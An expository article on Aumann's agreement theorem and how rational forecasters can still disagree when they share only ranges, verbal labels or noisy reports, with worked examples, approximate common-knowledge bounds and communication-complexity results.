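# Disagreement among rational forecasters who share only coarse or qualitative evidence

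## Aumann's agreement theorem and the ways evidence can be coarse

Aumann's agreement theorem is about Bayesians, people who start with some probabilities (their prior) and revise them by the rule of conditional probability when they learn something, which gives them their posterior. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two Bayesians with the same prior must have the same posterior for an event once their posteriors are common knowledge, which means that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. This holds even if they have seen quite different evidence and neither has shown it to the other. Aumann published the proof "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once the framework is in place.

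Pacuit and Yang (2025) point out in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* that the result underlies the "no-trade" theorems of economics, according to which rational traders who share a prior will not speculate against one another just because they hold different information. Similarly, if two forecasters know each other's exact probabilities and still disagree, some premise of the theorem must fail for them. But forecasters seldom exchange exact probabilities. They say "likely", or "somewhere between 20 and 40 percent", or "this before that", and sometimes their beliefs are no more precise than that. How much the theorem still requires them to agree depends on which steps of its proof hold for such coarse judgments.

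### States, partitions and common knowledge

The model begins with a finite set of states. A state is a complete description of how the world might be, including what each person learns in it. An event is a set of states, so that "it rains tomorrow" is the set of all states in which it rains tomorrow. The common prior P is one probability distribution over the states, and both people start from it. Each person also has an information partition, a division of the states into cells that do not overlap. Whatever the true state is, she learns which of her cells contains it and nothing finer. If that cell is C, her posterior for an event A is the share of C's probability that lies inside A:

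P(A | C) = P(A ∩ C) / P(C)

She knows an event when her whole cell lies inside it.

Aumann's own example has only four states, numbered 1 to 4, each with probability 1/4. The two people, here called Bob and Carly, have different information. Bob's cells are {1,2} and {3,4}, and Carly's are {1,2,3} and {4}. The event A is {1,4}, and the true state is 1. Bob learns that the state is in {1,2}, so he gives A a probability of 1/2. Carly learns that it is in {1,2,3}, so she gives A a probability of 1/3.

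They disagree, and each knows the other's probability. Bob knows Carly's because both of the states he considers possible lie in her cell {1,2,3}. Carly knows Bob's because each of his cells has one of its two states in A, so his probability is 1/2 in every state. But Carly does not know that Bob knows hers. She cannot rule out state 3, where Bob would have learned {3,4} and could not rule out that Carly was in her cell {4} and certain of A.

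Common knowledge leaves no gap of this kind at any level. Aumann gave a finite test for it, which avoids checking an endless list of conditions. The test starts at the true state, moves to any state that shares a cell with it in either person's partition, and repeats this from each new state until no more turn up. An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains every state reached this way. Liang (2022), in the graduate lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, pictures an ant that wanders inside a cell of one partition and may hop to the same state in the other. In the four-state example, the ant gets from state 1 to state 3 within Carly's cell and from state 3 to state 4 within Bob's. Because the ant can reach all four states and Carly's posterior in state 4 is 1, her posterior of 1/3 is not common knowledge, so her disagreement with Bob does not contradict the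 theorem.

### The theorem and its proof

In Aumann's agreement theorem, two agents have the same prior P, and every cell of their partitions has positive probability. For any event A and any state, if it is common knowledge at that state that one agent's posterior for A is q₁ and the other's is q₂, then q₁ = q₂.

For the proof, let M be the set of states that the ant can reach from the true one. Any cell with a state in M lies wholly inside M, since the ant can walk from that state to the rest of the cell. M is therefore a union of some of Bob's cells, say B₁ to Bₖ. Bob's posterior is common knowledge, so it equals q₁ in every one of those cells:

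P(A ∩ Bⱼ) = q₁ · P(Bⱼ) for each j.

Adding these equations gives P(A ∩ M) = q₁ · P(M), so P(A | M) = q₁. M is also a union of Carly's cells, so the same addition over her cells gives P(A | M) = q₂. The two posteriors are therefore equal.

The key step in the argument is averaging. If A has the same probability in every cell, it has that probability in the union of the cells. Bonanno (2015), an open-access textbook on game theory, proves this as a separate lemma. It holds because the probability of A over a union is a weighted average of its probabilities over the cells, and averaging equal numbers gives the same number whatever the weights. If Bob would assign A a probability of 1/2 in a cell of ten equally likely states and 1/2 in a cell of two, then six of the twelve states lie in A, and his probability over all twelve is again 1/2. Moving from the individual cells to M therefore removes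 the details of what Bob and Carly each saw.

Each of the proof's other premises can fail even when the averaging step holds. One is the common prior, which the proof uses only at the end. If Bob and Carly had different priors, each could still average over their own cells, but the results would be Bob's probability of A given M and Carly's, which need not be equal. Aumann took this premise from John Harsanyi, who held that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann saw that his theorem might count against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily". He did not think this conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic errors in working out a posterior, such as the biases that Tversky and Kahneman had recently described.

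The common prior assumption is also demanding, because opinions that are each reasonable alone may not fit any single prior. Bonanno gives an example with three people and three states, a, b and c. The first person cannot tell b from c and thinks them equally likely. The second cannot tell a from b and thinks them equally likely. The third cannot tell a from c and thinks a three times as likely as c. No single prior yields all three opinions, since the first two imply that a and c are equally likely.

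The theorem also assumes that Bob and Carly know each other's partitions. Aumann argued that this assumption loses no generality, because a state already includes how each person gets information. If Bob is unsure whether Carly has read a certain document, one can split each state into one in which she has read it and one in which she has not, and the common prior then covers that question too. But Bob and Carly must then share a prior over a much larger space, which includes every fact about who might have learned what.

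Approximate common knowledge is enough to keep posteriors close. Pacuit and Yang describe a result of Monderer and Samet, which Neeman later refined, that replaces "knows" with "assigns a probability of at least p". If two agents with a common prior have common belief of their posteriors to degree p, the posteriors differ by at most 1 − p. At p = 0.95, the gap is at most five percentage points. The agents can therefore have some doubt about what each other knows and still nearly agree, provided that the doubt is small at every level of "I know that you know".

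### Agreement by conversation

People usually have to talk to reach common knowledge of each other's opinions. Aumann sketched how this might happen with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is initially equally likely. Two people each toss the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

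Now suppose each of them makes several tosses without knowing how many the other made. One gets three heads and a tail, the other a head and three tails. Their posteriors are 2/3 and 1/3, the same as before, although each now has four times the evidence. Even an exact probability is a summary that leaves out how much evidence it rests on, so someone who hears "1/3" cannot tell whether it comes from one toss or four. Aumann doubted that one exchange would bring the two to agreement without further rounds.

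In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the agents have a common prior and finite partitions. The agents take turns announcing their posteriors. When Bob announces his, Carly rules out every state in which he would have announced something else, then announces her own posterior given the states that remain. Bob then does the same with hers. Every informative announcement rules out at least one of the speaker's original cells. There are finitely many cells, so the process stops, and Liang shows that it takes fewer steps than the total number of cells in the two partitions. By then the posteriors are common knowledge and the agreement theorem applies.

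An example from Liang shows the mechanism. There are nine equally likely states. Bob's partition is {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, {7,8,9} and Carly's is {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8}, {9}. The hypothesis is A = {3,4} and the true state is 1, so the hypothesis is false, though neither of them knows it. Before anyone speaks, Bob's posterior is 1/3 and Carly's is 1/2. Liang has them speak simultaneously, but in the conversation below they take turns, starting with Bob.

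| Step | Speaker | Announcement | States that the announcements so far leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob | 1/3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 2 | Carly | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | Bob | 1/3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | Carly | 1/3 | 1, 2, 3 |

Bob would first announce 1/3 if he were in either {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, and 0 if he were in {7,8,9}. His announcement of 1/3 therefore rules out states 7, 8 and 9, which Carly had already excluded, so she stays at 1/2. If she were in {5,6,7,8}, only states 5 and 6 would remain, and she would announce 0. Her announcement of 1/2 therefore rules out 5 and 6, which Bob had already excluded, so he stays at 1/3.

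Carly changes her forecast because Bob stays at 1/3. If Bob had been in {4,5,6}, her announcement of 1/2 would have left him with only state 4, and he would have moved to 1. Since he repeats 1/3, Carly can rule out state 4, which leaves her with {1,2,3} and a posterior of 1/3. Neither can then learn anything more from the other. In state 4, the same first two announcements, 1/3 and then 1/2, would have led them to agree on 1.

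In Liang's simultaneous version, the two announce posteriors of 1/3 and 1/2 twice before Carly revises hers to match. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that for any number n, there is an example in which both agents repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and agree at the nth.

The probability they agree on may differ from the one they would have reached by pooling all their evidence. In the nine-state example the two are the same, since the states common to Bob's cell and Carly's are {1,2,3}, which gives 1/3. They differ in an example with four equally likely states, where Bob's cells are {1,2} and {3,4}, Carly's are {1,3} and {2,4}, the hypothesis is {1,4}, and the true state is 1. Both start at 1/2 and would do so in every other state too, so they learn nothing from each other's announcements. If they had shown each other their cells, they would have known that the state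 was 1 and the hypothesis was true. According to Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, such cases are rare, and with probability 1 the agents reach the pooled answer in a single step. This is because, under a prior picked at random, no two cells give the same posterior except cells that settle the question, so the posterior reveals the cell, but only if the listener hears it to its last decimal.

Agreement also need not bring people closer to the truth. In Bonanno's example, two scientists both start by assigning a probability of 3/4 to a proposition that is in fact false. They run different experiments, after which one assigns it 12/14 and the other 15/21. After two exchanges of e-mail they agree on 7/9, which is slightly further from the truth than their initial 3/4.

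*Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis 2023) proves that almost any finite sequence of announced probabilities can be the opening of a conversation between two perfect Bayesians with a common prior. The only exception is that if one speaker announces 0 or 1, the other must agree at once. The announcements could even run 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 1/4 and then end in sudden agreement on 3/4. The proof constructs a set of states to fit the transcript, so it shows that a rational explanation exists, not that it is likely. Still, a record of two people talking for a while without converging does not by itself show that either is irrational or that they had different priors.

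### Four things that can be coarse

So far, the agents have held exact probabilities, announced them exactly, and agreed beforehand on what any piece of evidence would mean. Researchers have relaxed each of these conditions. Pacuit and Yang list versions of the theorem for agents who announce decisions instead of probabilities, for imprecise probabilities, and for ambiguous beliefs. It helps to separate four cases because they challenge different premises. Suppose two hydrologists want to know whether a river will flood before June.

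A forecaster may hold an exact belief but report it coarsely. Suppose she calculates a probability of 0.63 but tells another forecaster only "likely", because the bulletin she writes for has only five categories. Her prior and partition still meet Aumann's requirements, but only a range containing her posterior can become common knowledge. The proof needs the posterior itself to be the same in every cell of her partition that is consistent with what is common knowledge.

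The forecaster's belief may be coarse too. She can report only a range, such as 0.4 to 0.7, instead of a single figure like 0.63, because twelve years of gauge readings fit several models of the river and give her no reason to favour one. Her belief is usually represented by a set of priors, so the averaging step in Aumann's proof involves a set of values instead of one.

The forecaster may instead judge on a coarse scale, giving a verdict such as "more likely than not" or "this river before that one", because the farmer who asked her only has to decide whether to move his cattle. The proof then depends on whether verdicts obey their own version of the averaging step. If she would reach the same verdict in every cell, she must also reach it when she knows only that one of those cells contains the true state.

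Finally, the two forecasters may have the same evidence but interpret it differently. Both have read the same snow survey and know nothing else, but they disagree about how strongly deep snow indicates a flood, because the river has flooded too rarely for them to tell from the record. In Aumann's framework, a state includes how survey results relate to floods, so two people with a common prior over states and no information beyond the survey would have the same posterior. If these two have different posteriors, they did not start from a common prior.

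## What follows when only a range is common knowledge

If a colleague knows that the hydrologist's bulletin uses "likely" for anything from 0.5 to 0.8, that range can become common knowledge between them while her exact figure of 0.63 stays private. To see how much agreement this still requires, suppose Bob and Carly share a prior, and it is common knowledge that Bob's posterior for A lies between a₁ and b₁ and Carly's between a₂ and b₂.

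### Why the ranges must overlap

Let M again be the set of states that the ant can reach from the true one. Bob's posterior may now vary from cell to cell within M, but it never leaves his range. For each of his cells Bⱼ in M,

a₁ · P(Bⱼ) ≤ P(A ∩ Bⱼ) ≤ b₁ · P(Bⱼ).

Adding these inequalities over his cells gives a₁ ≤ P(A | M) ≤ b₁, because an average of numbers in a range stays in the range. Doing the same over Carly's cells gives a₂ ≤ P(A | M) ≤ b₂. Both ranges contain P(A | M), so they overlap. Aumann's theorem is the case where each range is a single number.

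Ranges of 0.1–0.3 for Bob and 0.4–0.7 for Carly are therefore impossible, since P(A | M) would have to be at most 0.3 and at least 0.4. This argument doesn't rule out ranges of 0.3–0.6 and 0.5–0.8, because they overlap. But posteriors in overlapping ranges can still be far apart. The largest possible gap is the larger of b₁ − a₂ and b₂ − a₁, which here are 0.1 and 0.5. A gap of 0.5 would require Bob's posterior to be 0.3 and Carly's to be 0.8, even though P(A | M) must lie between 0.5 and 0.6.

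An example with sixty equally likely states shows that this can happen. Bob and Carly each have one cell of ten states and one of fifty. The table gives the number of states in each combination of cells and how many of those states are in A.

| | Carly's small cell | Carly's large cell | Bob's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's small cell | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 10 = 0.3 |
| Bob's large cell | 5 of 5 | 25 of 45 | 30 of 50 = 0.6 |
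| Carly's posterior | 8 of 10 = 0.8 | 25 of 50 = 0.5 | 33 of 60 = 0.55 |

Each of Bob's cells overlaps both of Carly's, so the ant can reach every state and M is the whole set. Bob's posterior is between 0.3 and 0.6 and Carly's is between 0.5 and 0.8 in all sixty states, so both ranges are common knowledge. Yet in the five states at the top left, Bob's posterior is 0.3 and Carly's is 0.8.

Averaging does limit how often such a gap can occur. Bob's posterior must average at least 0.5 over M and never exceeds 0.6, so it can equal 0.3 on at most a third of M.

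If the ranges share only an endpoint, the forecasters must agree exactly. Suppose Bob's range is 0.3–0.5 and Carly's is 0.5–0.8. Then P(A | M) must be 0.5, the only value in both ranges. Since 0.5 is the top of Bob's range, his posteriors can average 0.5 only if he is at 0.5 in every cell. Carly must also be at 0.5 in every cell, because 0.5 is the bottom of her range.

This case matters for bets. Suppose Bob is willing to pay 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 if the river floods, and Carly is willing to sell it at that price. Then Bob's probability of a flood is at least 0.5 and Carly's is at most 0.5. If both facts are common knowledge, both probabilities are exactly 0.5 and neither expects to gain. Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982), in *Don't Bet on It*, modelled how two people reach that conclusion by talking. If they share a prior and know each other's partitions, discussing whether a proposed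 bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable.

The overlap result also follows from a more general theorem in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026). The theorem limits the gap between the posteriors to the sum of the widths of the two ranges. For the ranges in the table, that sum is 0.6, but the largest possible gap is 0.5 because the sum counts the overlap from 0.5 to 0.6 twice.

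### Common p-belief

Common knowledge of a range is still a lot to ask. Carly may suspect that the bulletin has a misprint, or Bob may not be sure that she has read it. Monderer and Samet's notion of common belief to degree p, or common p-belief, allows for such doubts. Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, uses their definition, which has two parts:

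- An event E is *evident p-belief* if, in every state of E, both people give E a probability of at least p.
- An event R is *common p-belief* at the true state if that state lies in an evident p-belief event E, and both people give R a probability of at least p in every state of E.

The definition is equivalent to an infinite list of conditions: both people believe R to degree p, both believe to degree p that they both believe R to degree p, and so on.

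The proof that the posteriors differ by at most 1 − p follows Aumann's, except that it replaces the single set M with two sets that nearly coincide. Let R be the event that Bob's posterior for A is r₁ and Carly's is r₂, and suppose R is common p-belief. Let F₁ be the union of Bob's cells in which he gives E a probability of at least p, and let F₂ be the corresponding union for Carly.

F₁ and F₂ both contain E. Bob gives E a probability of at least p in each cell of F₁, so the probability of E given F₁ is at least p. The probability of F₂ given F₁ is therefore also at least p. By the same reasoning, the probability of F₁ given F₂ is at least p.

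Bob's posterior is also r₁ throughout F₁. Each of his cells there contains some state of E, and in that state he gives R a positive probability, which he can do only if his posterior is r₁. Averaging over his cells gives P(A | F₁) = r₁, and averaging over Carly's gives P(A | F₂) = r₂.

Finally, let x be the probability of A in the part that F₁ and F₂ share. Then r₁ is a weighted average of x, with a weight of at least p, and some other number between 0 and 1. The other number can pull r₁ down at most to p·x and up at most to p·x + (1 − p):

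p·x ≤ r₁ ≤ p·x + (1 − p).

The same holds for r₂. Both posteriors lie in one interval of length 1 − p, so they cannot be further apart than that.

Monderer and Samet's original bound, 2(1 − p), was twice as large as Neeman's. It rules out no gap when p is 0.5 or less, whereas Neeman's still rules out gaps above 0.5 at p = 0.5. Pacuit and Yang have since extended Neeman's bound to measures of belief other than probability.

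Neeman also showed that no tighter bound holds. His example has three states, which at p = 0.9 have probabilities of 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11. Carly cannot tell the first state from the second, Bob cannot tell the second from the third, and A consists of the first two. In the middle state, Carly is certain of A, while Bob gives it a probability of 0.9. Each also gives the middle state a probability of 0.9, so their posteriors for A are common 0.9-belief there, and they differ by exactly 0.1.

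The proof also works for ranges, because an average of posteriors in a range stays in that range. If two ranges are common p-belief, some value in one lies within 1 − p of some value in the other. The ranges 0.1–0.3 and 0.4–0.7, which cannot be common knowledge, are 0.1 apart, so they can be common p-belief only if p is at most 0.9. They can be common 0.9-belief if Neeman's example is changed so that only a third of the middle state's probability belongs to A. The states Bob considers possible then have a total probability of 10/11, of which 3/11 is in A, so his posterior is 0.3. For Carly the figures are 10/11 and 4/11, so hers is 0.4.

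### How much doubt agreement can survive

Common p-belief can fail completely even when almost nothing is in doubt. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) gives an example whose states can be read as numbers of e-mails. Suppose Bob sends Carly a bulletin with probability 0.99, and each e-mail has a 1% chance of getting lost. Whenever an e-mail arrives, even if it is itself a confirmation, the recipient's computer automatically sends a confirmation back, until one of the messages is lost.

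If Carly has received nothing, she thinks it slightly more likely that Bob wrote nothing than that his bulletin was lost. If Bob has had no reply, he thinks the bulletin is slightly more likely to have been lost than Carly's confirmation. Each further confirmation moves this doubt one level higher in their beliefs about each other's beliefs, but doesn't remove it. However many messages get through, it is never common p-belief that Bob sent a bulletin, for any p of one half or more.

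If the two ignored their mailboxes, they would both give that fact a probability of 0.99, and it would be common 0.99-belief. Because more information has made the fact less "common", Morris distinguishes *weak common p-belief*, which Geanakoplos introduced in a survey of common knowledge. An event is weak common p-belief if it is common p-belief given what people know, or would be if they ignored some of that information.

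Weak common p-belief is enough for agreement. Morris proves that posteriors that are weak common p-belief differ by at most 2(1 − p). In the e-mail example, if Bob and Carly held a particular pair of posteriors exactly when Bob had sent a bulletin, those posteriors could differ by at most two percentage points. Agreement does not require the endless chain of confirmations, which matters a great deal when people have to coordinate their actions.

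Morris also proves a partial converse. Suppose an event has positive probability and finitely many states, and is made up of something Bob can recognise and something Carly can recognise. If the event is weak common p-belief in no state, then some quantity between 0 and 1 has an expected value, throughout the event, of ½ + (1 − p)/4 for one of them and ½ − (1 − p)/4 for the other. At p = 0.9, these values are 0.525 and 0.475. Weak common p-belief is therefore close to the minimum needed for approximate agreement.

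### Two kinds of slack

A single number p covers both people's uncertainty about whether they are in the situation that would make a fact public and the possibility that the fact doesn't hold even there. Pawlowitsch and colleagues give each its own number. They also describe a person's information as the collection of events whose occurrence she can determine, called a σ-algebra. With a finite partition, these events are the unions of its cells, but the description also covers models with a continuum of states.

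Models in which posteriors vary continuously need ranges. If Bob's posterior can take any value between 0 and 1 and varies smoothly with what he sees, the probability that it is exactly 0.63 is usually zero, so a theorem about exact posteriors has no event of positive probability to apply to. A theorem about ranges can still apply, because the probability that his posterior lies between 0.6 and 0.7 is positive.

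In Aumann's model, common knowledge of a fact R requires an event E, such as M, that is a union of Bob's cells and also of Carly's, and that lies inside R. Pawlowitsch and colleagues relax these conditions by two amounts, δ and ε. They call R *(δ, ε)-common knowledge on E* if

- Bob can settle some event that differs from E only by states with total probability at most δ · P(E), and so can Carly, though perhaps with a different event, and
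- the part of E that lies outside R has probability at most ε · P(E).

δ measures how badly E fits what each person can observe, and ε measures how often R fails on E. When both are zero, the definition reduces to ordinary common knowledge. It is equivalent to an endless hierarchy of "each knows that the other knows", with the same δ and ε at every level. Common knowledge is defined here on an event rather than at a state because, once some error is allowed, many events can satisfy the definition and there is no largest one.

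Their agreement theorem concerns ranges directly. Suppose it is (δ, ε)-common knowledge on E that Bob's posterior lies in [a₁, b₁] and Carly's in [a₂, b₂], and that 3δ + 2ε ≤ 1. Then there are values q₁ in Bob's range and q₂ in Carly's such that

|q₁ − q₂| ≤ (2δ + ε) / (1 + δ) ≤ 2(δ + ε).

The ranges no longer have to overlap, but the gap between them cannot exceed this bound. For δ = ε = 0.03, the exact bound is 0.09/1.03, or about 0.087, so ranges of 0.1–0.3 and 0.4–0.7, which are 0.1 apart, are still impossible. The simpler bound, 2(δ + ε), is 0.12 and would not exclude them. At δ = ε = 0.04, the exact bound rises to about 0.115 and no longer excludes them either.

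The proof reuses the central step of Neeman's proof. It discards the cells in which R has probability zero. Bob's approximation to E and Carly's then each cover at least (1 − δ − ε)/(1 + δ) of the other. Substituting that fraction for p in 1 − p gives the bound.

The theorem also holds for expectations. Instead of the probability of a flood, Bob and Carly could estimate the share of the valley's fields that will be under water, or any other quantity between 0 and 1. If ranges for their expected values are (δ, ε)-common knowledge, the same bound applies. For a quantity on another scale, such as a water level between 0 and 10 metres, one multiplies the bound by the length of the scale.

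Pawlowitsch and colleagues do not say whether their bound can be improved, but an example with δ = ε = 0.1 and 1,010 equally likely states in five groups shows that it cannot.

| Group | States | In A? | Bob's posterior | Carly's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 8 | no | 3/11 | 0 |
| T | 1 | yes | 3/11 | 0.001 |
| U | 1 | yes | 3/11 | 1 |
| V | 1 | yes | 3/11 | 1 |
| W | 999 | no | 0 | 0.001 |

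Bob cannot tell S, T, U and V apart, so his cell has eleven states, three of them in A. Carly can tell all the groups apart except T and W. Let E be the ten states in S, T and U, and let R be the claim that Bob's posterior is 3/11 and Carly's is at most 0.001. Bob's cell differs from E by one state, V. Carly can tell whether the state is in the union of S and U, which differs from E by one state, T. R fails on E only in U. V, T and U are each a tenth the size of E, so R is (0.1, 0.1)-common knowledge on E. By the theorem, the ranges can be at most 0.3/1.1 = 3/11 apart. They are 3/11 − 0.001 apart, and making W larger brings this distance as close to 3/11 as one likes.

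Each of the two approaches to approximate common knowledge can be converted into the other. According to Pawlowitsch and colleagues, (δ, ε)-common knowledge implies weak common p-belief with p = (1 − max(δ, ε))/(1 + δ), if δ is at most 1/3 and 2ε + δ is at most 1. Conversely, weak common p-belief implies (δ, ε)-common knowledge with δ and ε both equal to (1 − p)/p. Each conversion is the best possible, but converting from weak common p-belief and back turns p into 2p − 1, so 0.95 becomes 0.90.

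The translation also shows that Neeman's bound of 1 − p does not carry over to weak common p-belief. In the example with five groups, R is weak common p-belief with p = 9/11, so the bound would be 2/11, but the posteriors are nearly 3/11 apart. Morris's bound of 2(1 − p), or 4/11, does hold. If people can ignore some of their information, the bound therefore needs at least part of the factor of two that Neeman removed.

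### Inexact announcements as noise

Pawlowitsch and colleagues also model inexactness as noise in a conversation. Bob and Carly repeatedly tell each other their current expected values of some quantity X, and each message has an error whose variance is at most ε. In the limit, the expected squared difference between their estimates is at most 2√(ε · Var(X)).

For the probability of an event, Var(X) is at most 1/4. If messages are typically off by one percentage point, ε is 0.0001 and the expected squared difference is at most 0.01, so the typical gap is at most ten points. The gap closes over many rounds if the errors average zero and are independent from one message to the next, because they then cancel out.

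The theorem makes no assumption about the shape of the noise, so it also covers rounding. If Bob and Carly round every announcement to the nearest 10 percentage points, each error is at most 5 points, and the typical gap in the limit is at most about 22 points. Rounding errors may not cancel out, because a forecaster whose probability stays at 63% announces 60% every time.

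## Conversations conducted in a few words

Repeating a rounded figure may tell the listener nothing new, so forecasters who exchange coarse reports can stop learning from each other while they still disagree. Whether this happens depends on what their words refer to.

### A word with a fixed meaning

Suppose the chance of a flood depends on whether the snow in the hills is deep or thin and whether the soil in the valley is dry or wet. The four combinations are equally likely. Bob has measured the snow and Carly the soil. Each estimates the chance of a flood by averaging over the two possible results of the other's measurement.

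| | Dry soil | Wet soil | Bob's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep snow | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Thin snow | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Carly's probability | 0.6 | 0.9 | |

In fact the snow is deep and the soil is dry, so Bob's probability is 0.9 and Carly's is 0.6. If they use the word "likely" for any probability of at least 0.5, both say "likely". But Bob would also have said it if the snow were thin, and Carly if the soil were wet, so neither learns anything. Repeating the word won't change either probability. This doesn't violate the overlap result for ranges, because the only common knowledge about their probabilities is that both are at least 0.5.

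If they exchanged exact numbers, they would agree almost at once. Carly would infer from Bob's 0.9 that the snow is deep and move to 0.8. She would have moved to 1.0 if the soil had been wet, so when she announces 0.8, Bob would know that it is dry and also move to 0.8.

A better cutoff helps only partly. If "likely" starts at 0.7, Carly learns from Bob's word that the snow is deep and moves to 0.8. She then says "likely", but she would also say it at 1.0, so Bob stays at 0.9. More words would fix this table, but any fixed list, however long, fails for some tables, because the four chances can be so close together that a single word covers them all.

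### Words that refer to a moving estimate

Three words are enough if their meaning changes as the conversation goes on. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson imagines an observer who has the same prior as the two speakers and hears everything they say, but has no other evidence. Both speakers can work out the observer's probability, since it depends only on the prior and on what they have said. Each speaker in turn says "high" if her own probability is clearly above the observer's, "low" if it is clearly below, and "medium" otherwise.

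In the flood example the public estimate starts at 0.75, the average of the four chances. Bob, at 0.9, says "high". He would have said "low" with thin snow, so the observer now knows that the snow is deep, and the public estimate rises to 0.9. Carly has learned the same thing and is at 0.8, so she says "low". This reveals the dry soil and brings the public estimate down to 0.8, where Bob joins it. The two words identify the true combination in every case:

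| Snow and soil | Bob's word | Public estimate | Carly's word | Public estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, dry | high | 0.9 | low | 0.8 |
| Deep, wet | high | 0.9 | high | 1.0 |
| Thin, dry | low | 0.6 | low | 0.4 |
| Thin, wet | low | 0.6 | high | 0.8 |

Carly says "low" just after raising her own probability of a flood from 0.6 to 0.8, because 0.8 is below the public estimate of 0.9. A latecomer who took the word as her opinion about floods would wrongly conclude that she thinks a flood is unlikely. Bob can use her answer only because he knows what the public estimate was when she spoke.

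*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) compares such protocols to financial markets, in which each trader in turn reveals part of what she expects. One can think of buying as saying "high", selling as saying "low" and leaving the price alone as saying "medium".

### How long the conversation takes

Aaronson asked how many messages two people need before they roughly agree. He lets them stop when their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ under their common prior. One estimate is "clearly above" or "clearly below" another if they differ by more than ε/4.

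With exact numbers, at most 1/(δε²) messages are enough. With the three words, the number is still of order 1/(δε²), and each word takes only two bits, so for a fixed δ the total is of order 1/ε² bits. The bound does not depend on how much evidence either person has.

The proof for exact numbers tracks the mean square of each person's estimate, the average of its square over all the states. In the flood example, Bob's estimate is 0.9 or 0.6, so its mean square is (0.81 + 0.36)/2 = 0.585. After Carly hears his number, her estimate is 0.8, 1.0, 0.4 or 0.8, and its mean square is 0.61. The difference, 0.025, equals the average squared gap between their estimates at that point.

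This holds in general, because after hearing Bob's number, Carly bases her estimate on all the information in his number and more. If the gap between them is still above ε with a probability of at least δ, the mean square of the estimates has risen by more than δε². The same is true when Carly replies. Estimates between 0 and 1 can't have a mean square above 1, so the gap can be that large at most 1/(δε²) times.

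For the three words, Aaronson also applies similar accounting to the public estimate. After a "high", the public estimate becomes an average of numbers that were all more than ε/4 above its previous value, so it must rise by more than ε/4. The argument is quite loose and gives a bound of 3072/(δε²) words. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is about three million words, against 1,000 messages for exact numbers. Aaronson did not try to reduce the constant. Both figures are upper limits, and the flood example needs only two words.

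Some conversations are slow. Aaronson constructs a case in which each person holds a long string of random plus and minus signs, and the quantity they are estimating depends on products of one person's signs with the other's. Each number a person announces reveals one of that person's signs. The listener can then work out one more product, which moves the listener's estimate 2ε away from the speaker's. Each message therefore replaces one disagreement with another of the same size, and the two people need almost 1/ε² messages to agree.

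Oddly, the two forecasters would do better by adding noise to what they say. Two messages are enough if each forecaster sends a short batch of signs at once and replaces more and more of them with random ones further along the batch. Each sign then matters slightly less than the one before, so no large disagreement remains at the end. Aaronson also gives a case where any exchange takes at least on the order of log(1/ε) bits, so no method can always be very short.

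Frongillo and colleagues state Aaronson's bound as order 1/ε. The bound looks much improved in this form mostly because they define ε differently. In their definition, two people agree to within ε when a quarter of their mean squared gap is at most ε, so ε scales with the square of the gap. A typical gap of 0.1 (the square root of the mean squared gap) corresponds to ε = 0.0025, which makes 1/ε equal to 400.

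When the forecasters exchange exact numbers, the bound follows from the same accounting. As long as the mean squared gap is above 4ε, each message adds more than 4ε to a total that cannot exceed 1, so there are at most 1/(4ε) such messages. Frongillo and colleagues say that a straightforward modification of Aaronson's proofs gives a bound of the same order, 1/ε, for the three words. Their own general theorem, which covers many other measures of disagreement, gives order 1/ε².

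### What the speakers must share

Like Aumann's theorem, these results assume a common prior and partitions that both speakers know. Bob can decode "low" only if he knows which findings would have led Carly to say it.

The guarantee also depends on the prior. δ is a probability under that prior, so Aaronson proves only that both people expect, before they talk, to end up close. They may still end up far apart if the world is in a state that both thought nearly impossible. He conjectures that a guarantee covering every state would sometimes require a conversation about as long as the evidence itself.

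In the model, a Bayesian who states his probability to someone with the same prior also always expects her next estimate to equal his on average, however far apart they started. When Bob announces 0.9, for example, he doesn't know whether Carly will move to 0.8 or 1.0, but the average of the two is 0.9. Aaronson points out that real opponents, by contrast, seldom start an argument expecting to convince or be convinced.

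Aaronson shows that people who can only estimate their probabilities by sampling possible states can imitate the ideal conversation if they add random noise to their messages. Without noise, a tiny error near a cutoff could turn a "medium" into a "high". The computation time doesn't depend on how much evidence they have, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). At ε = δ = 0.1 that exponent is on the order of a billion, and Aaronson calls the procedure impractical.

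The bound on the number of messages is larger when the agents don't share a prior. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, lets two agents start from different priors and obtains a bound of order D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states. D can be large, since thirty yes-or-no facts give about a billion states. Updating on evidence would not be enough for such agents, because two people with different priors and no private evidence have nothing to update on. Nayebi shows that they can, with high probability, find a common prior.

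### Three people and private channels

Rohit Parikh and Paul Krasucki studied which kinds of message lead to agreement, and in what order people have to speak. Krasucki extended their joint work in his dissertation, *Knowledge, Consensus and Communication* (1988). He assumes that everyone uses the same rule for turning what they know into a message, such as "state your probability" or "say whether a flood is likely", and examines whether they all end up sending the same message.

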